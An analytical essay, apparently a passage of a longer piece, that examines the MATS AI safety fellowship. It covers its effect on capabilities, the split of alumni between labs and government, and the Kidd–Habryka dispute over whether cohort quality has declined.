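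Another objection applies to much alignment research, wherever people do it. A method that makes today's models follow instructions reliably also makes them more useful, so companies can sell them and build stronger ones sooner. If the method then fails on systems smarter than people, it has brought the danger closer without solving the problem. A commenter who raised this objection in the 2026 discussion rejected its most extreme form, but thought that most MATS research dealt with the short-range problem of making today's models follow instructions.

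This would change the calculation more than anything else. If half of the 80 safety hires each do half as much harm as a capabilities hire, the program's effect is 40*b* − 30*h*, which is negative when *h* is more than 1.33 times *b*.

The main reply is that people may not have to solve the later problem alone, because well-behaved AI systems of the near future could do much of the research on aligning their successors. Kidd has built this assumption into his estimates of how many safety researchers the field needs. If AI improves too quickly for that, he wrote, alignment looks much harder, and he is "honestly not sure what research is most effective". He has also classified about half of the technical research that MATS supports as basic research, which has less immediate commercial use. How much harm short-range alignment does therefore depends largely on how fast AI improves, which cannot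 be determined from career data.

### Government and policy instead

In 2024 a critic who worked in AI policy argued that even useful lab jobs were the wrong priority. In a survey, Winter 2023-24 fellows had been most interested in working at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The labs are popular and can outbid governments for technical talent, so the critic thought one more good researcher would matter more at a government institute or an independent evaluator. The critic also thought MATS was partly responsible for the fellows' preferences, because it chose the mentors and the mentors chose the fellows. ERA, by comparison, planned to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance.

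Kidd answered that the fellows' research explained much of their interest in labs. In that cohort, 44% worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and 17% on overseeing or controlling AI systems, and the labs had some of the best teams in both areas. He also said that MATS had tried to add policy mentors. It approached seven for Summer 2023, but only one was interested. It then contacted 25 people for the next programs and had confirmed four governance mentors for Summer 2024. He thought other fellowships were already making good use of the available policy talent.

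Kidd later added that 87% of alumni were interested in working at a government AI safety institute and that several had joined the British one. Joseph Bloom, who attended MATS in Winter 2023-24, now leads the British institute's work on model transparency. MATS has not published how many alumni actually work in government.

The shortage of mentors was a fair excuse in 2024, when few policy researchers were willing to mentor. It is less convincing now that MATS has a policy track and far more prospective mentors than it can use. How future cohorts divide between labs and government will depend much more on which mentors MATS selects.

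## Whether fellows have become better or worse as MATS grew

A count of alumni in safety jobs doesn't measure how well each cohort understands AI risk. In November 2025 Kidd and Habryka argued in public about whether that understanding had declined with each new cohort. Kidd had just written *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), which calls for much faster growth in the field. He wrote there that he didn't really understand the worry that growth would dilute the field's quality, since selective programs such as MATS could keep their standards high. In the comments he added that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years.

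Habryka replied that the median participant had very obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a program, half of the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all" (a threat to humanity's survival). He said they might be better machine learning researchers than the early fellows, but thought they contributed less to the field. He had assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it in exchange for larger cohorts.

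Kidd said that, in his experience, the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He cited mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on the CodeSignal coding test as evidence that fellows had improved. He also gave MATS's acceptance rates.

### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, its first program with open applications, and 4.3% in Summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who entered the first stage; MATS accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage. The two programs had 31 and 98 fellows, which implies roughly 94 and 2,300 applicants. Places tripled while applications rose about 24-fold.

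Whether more competition for each place produces better fellows depends on who applies and what MATS selects for. Suppose 200 of the 2,300 applicants in 2025 understood the arguments about AI risk well, and MATS chose its 98 fellows on coding skill alone. If coding skill is unrelated to understanding the arguments, only about 9 of the 98 would understand them well, even though MATS turned away more than 95% of applicants. If MATS had selected for understanding instead, all 98 could have understood the arguments well.

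Habryka also worried about applicants who learn to look like what a program wants. As a fellowship gains money and prestige, more people apply for those reasons, and the signs that once identified committed researchers become less reliable. The acceptance rate would fall whether MATS were attracting these applicants or better ones, so it can't show which is happening. Kidd agreed that he had not meant the rate as counter-evidence on its own.

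He also compared MATS with SPAR, a remote program that allows part-time work and had taken about 300 people in its latest round. He would bet that the average SPAR participant had significantly less research impact than the average MATS fellow. Habryka did not dispute this, since he had never claimed that MATS would do as well by admitting everyone. His complaint compared MATS fellows in 2025 with earlier ones.

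### Mentor ratings and coding scores

Mentors' ratings are better evidence because mentors see the fellows' work, but the mentors have changed along with the fellows. Suppose mentors who want conceptual thinkers give an average score of 6 and mentors who want engineers give an average of 8. If conceptual mentors fall from half of all mentors to a fifth, the overall average rises from 7 to 7.6 even if the fellows haven't improved.

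Habryka suspected something like this and asked about ratings for individual mentors over time. Kidd had no charts prepared, but he called Habryka's reading "basically correct". He said that more and more mentors care mainly about how well a fellow can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and not about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He considered this a good thing. But higher ratings would then show only that fellows are better at what current mentors want, and fellows' strategic understanding could have declined at the same time.

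The other two measures have a similar weakness. CodeSignal tests programming, which Habryka had already conceded might have improved. After Winter 2023-24, MATS also planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability. Job placements depend on demand as well as on the quality of fellows, and the frontier labs were growing fast.

MATS does not appear to have published its ratings, placements or coding scores by cohort. Unsigned analyses from May 2026 cover ratings from several cohorts, but MATS does not seem to have publicly confirmed that the analyses are its own, so they are not a sound basis for deciding who is right.

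### What fellows understand about AI risk

Simon Lermen, who attended MATS in Summer 2023 and Summer 2025, called Habryka's remark about half the fellows "sadly somewhat true". Some people he talked to in 2025 had no particular concern about existential risk and seemed never to have thought about it. But he believed most fellows were very concerned. When he informally polled them about a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger that AI could kill everyone, a significant minority seemed to have preordered it.

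The poll is a rough guide, since Lermen gave no numbers and many people who know Yudkowsky's argument would not buy his book. Still, if most fellows were very concerned, "half" is probably too high an estimate of how many couldn't explain the risk. Lermen's account also gives little sign that concern had collapsed since 2023, because he wrote that people strongly focused on existential risk were the exception in both of his cohorts.

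Any large decline may therefore have come earlier. One commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had followed AI safety for years and wanted something like a summer internship. Most of them would soon have applied, so they would have made up a smaller share of later, larger cohorts. This could have caused a decline even if MATS made no mistakes in selection.

The only published ratings of fellows' motivation are from Winter 2023-24, when mentors gave fellows high scores for commitment. Those scores make it unlikely that half of that cohort had no idea why the work mattered. But they don't settle the argument about 2025, and a committed fellow may still understand the problem poorly.

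MATS may also teach fellows less about AI safety than it used to. Lermen remembered having to take an online course on AI safety fundamentals before the 2023 program, but not before the 2025 one. Kidd said that MATS had repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but that fellows had shown less interest in them than in its seminars. One reader blamed this lack of interest on competition for extension funding, which gives fellows a reason to stick to their projects. Kidd doubted that the pressure was still strong, because most of the latest cohort had received an extension.

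Lermen doubted that an hour's course would help someone who had never thought seriously about the danger, and wanted MATS to select people who already understood it instead. He wanted applicants to answer basic questions without the internet or an AI model, such as why a system trained by trial and error could come to seek power, or why humanity might get only one chance to align a system smarter than people. He also thought MATS should say on its website that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who mainly want to improve their CV.

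A critic of this plan pointed out that applicants would learn the expected answers, just as they practise for coding tests. The same questions would be more informative in an anonymous survey at the end of the program, when fellows are no longer competing for a place.

Another commenter defended the worry about dilution by referring to "Eternal September", an internet term for a community that newcomers join faster than they can absorb its culture. The commenter argued that when a field grows faster than a certain rate, new people mostly learn from each other instead of learning what the field already knows and passing it on. The commenter added that screening many applicants takes skilled people's time and makes good candidates easier to overlook.

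This is a real risk for MATS because fellows learn so much from one another. In the 2024 alumni survey, more people put a high value on their peers than on their mentors. But MATS has also added mentors faster than fellows, so newcomers have more mentors to learn from. Whether they learn about AI risk from those mentors depends on what the mentors care about.

### Average fellows and exceptional ones

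Lermen guessed that quality had fallen slightly between his 2023 and 2025 cohorts. He met excellent people in 2025, but fewer who impressed him as much as the best of 2023. However, the 2023 cohort also had more people he considered very incompetent.

Another commenter offered an explanation that fits this pattern. In this account, early fellows were chosen more for their interest in an obscure subject, while recent fellows were chosen for coding skill. The early fellows may have been somewhat worse on average but varied more, so their cohorts could have produced more people at the very top. The commenter called this about 80% "armchair reasoning".

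A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ability follows a bell curve in two cohorts. The early cohort has 60 people, with an average ability of 6 on some open-ended scale and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2. The later one has 98 people, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the early cohort would have 1.4 people above 10 and the later one only 0.1. The later cohort would produce about a tenth as many exceptional people, even though it is larger and has a higher average.

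These numbers are invented, and one former fellow's impressions cannot establish the real spread. But MATS has acknowledged that a handful of fellows may produce most of a cohort's impact. If so, Kidd could be right about the typical fellow even if the program's total impact fell. In that case, Habryka would be wrong about the median but right to worry about the program's direction.

### Which skills the field needs

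Much of the disagreement would remain even if MATS published every score it has. Kidd sorts people in AI safety into types. An "Iterator" is good at running experiments and improving existing methods, a "Connector" links theory to experiments and opens new lines of research, and an "Amplifier" is good at managing and supporting other researchers. He was confident that MATS was getting better at finding and training people, predominantly Iterators. He said the proportion of strong Connectors seemed to have fallen, but their number had generally risen as cohorts grew.

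The share of strong Connectors can easily fall while their number rises. If one cohort had 12 among 60 fellows and a later one had 13 among 98, the share would have fallen from 20% to 13%. A visitor who talks to a few fellows would notice the lower share. Someone who wants as many original researchers as possible should care more about the total, unless the lower share makes the fellowship a worse place for them to develop.

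Habryka doubted that Kidd's types were real or captured the differences that matter. He judged fellows partly by whether he would want to hire them at Lightcone, where he needs people who believe in its mission. He thought large organisations push programs like MATS to supply "line-worker talent" because they have the most jobs to fill, but that the field is also short of people who can decide what to work on. The argument over philosophical and practical skills predates this exchange. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, addressed to the program under its former name, argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually competent in the philosophy of science because their field has no settled framework.

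People who disagreed with Lermen's proposals answered that the field is now short of people to carry out research. One of them argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, and that serious experiments require complicated training systems. Someone with no technical skill is also likely to misjudge which ideas will work. On this view, a fellow who builds good research tools can reduce existential risk without believing in it.

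This argument is partly convincing, because a program full of strategists who can't run an experiment would waste mentors' time. But as another commenter replied, a surplus of ideas among senior researchers is nothing new, and many of those ideas may not be worth testing. The case for execution also weakens as AI systems do more of it. Lermen thought AI could already do much of the implementation. Kidd himself expected mentors to value strategic knowledge more as AI replaced or supplemented Iterators.

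Motivation also affects what fellows do afterwards. MATS can't control what alumni do, so someone who enjoys machine learning but doesn't care about the risk will tend to follow pay and prestige, which often lead to capabilities work. The commenter who had defended execution eventually conceded some of this. The commenter now thought that mentors should have a large say in whom they take, but that they may choose whoever will finish the current project, and that MATS could correct for this by favouring people likely to reduce risk over a whole career. With about 23 applicants for each place in Summer 2025, MATS can probably select for both skill and commitment.

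One MATS mentor, apparently Richard Ngo, complained instead that a large majority of the projects at the most recent poster session struck him as "shallow". He had only skimmed them, and he granted that deep work is hard to complete in three months. But he also blamed incentives, because a fellow's career benefits most from a project with results that others can easily judge. He was not convinced that concern about existential risk should be the main test for technical researchers, and preferred people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works. He had chosen his own latest fellows partly for their willingness to sit and think without producing easily judged results.

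MATS's *Richard Ngo* page describes his stream in a way that fits these remarks. The stream has no required qualifications, and fellows may study almost anything as long as they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of it. In reply to the remarks, Habryka said he could become quite excited about a program devoted to understanding intelligence, so he does not judge the field only by whether people agree with him about existential risk. But most of the projects on display would apparently have failed Ngo's test too.

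### Who decides what fellows work on

Habryka thought the biggest problem at MATS was that "approximately no one on the staff is a great researcher" or even attempts the kind of work the program teaches. He argued that this makes it much harder for them to steer the program. Kidd did not dispute this description. MATS relies heavily on outside experts to choose its mentors and says it wants their opinions to reflect a range of perspectives in the field. Kidd said it also deliberately picks some mentors for diversity. By his figures, MATS accepted every mentor who applied for Summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for Winter 2026.

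That is a sensible way to judge a proposal in a specialist area, but it doesn't settle who decides the program's overall priorities. Habryka argued that even mentors who do good research often don't know what matters most for the field. Another critic, whom Kidd addressed as Jeremy, accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, and that the committee's advice and feedback from past fellows had informed a difficult decision. Jeremy confirmed he had meant those two. He called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, but still thought deferring to a committee was a poor excuse for its priorities.

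MATS seems able to change course, judging by its research topics. In Winter 2023-24, 52% of fellows' presentations were about interpretability, and MATS then announced that it would reduce that share and set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. A commenter who had criticised the concentration at the time said that MATS did move away from it, and had a higher opinion of the program as a result.

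Conceptual research still seems to have declined at MATS. One reader found that only two of the five mentors listed under "Agency" in late 2025, including Ngo, worked on the basic principles of how agents behave. The reader remembered about six such mentors in an early cohort, probably Winter 2022-23, which had 17 mentors in total. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) treats the projects offered by MATS and three other programs as bets on where to train new researchers. By that reading, MATS has chosen to bet more heavily on experiments, which doesn't prove that its fellows are less able.

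Lermen suggested that a strong researcher in charge might give MATS a clearer direction, but he saw a risk that the program would commit entirely to the wrong one. He imagined Nate Soares, an opinionated critic of mainstream alignment research, removing 80% of the mentors and cutting the program to between 10 and 20 people. He wasn't sure this would work well.
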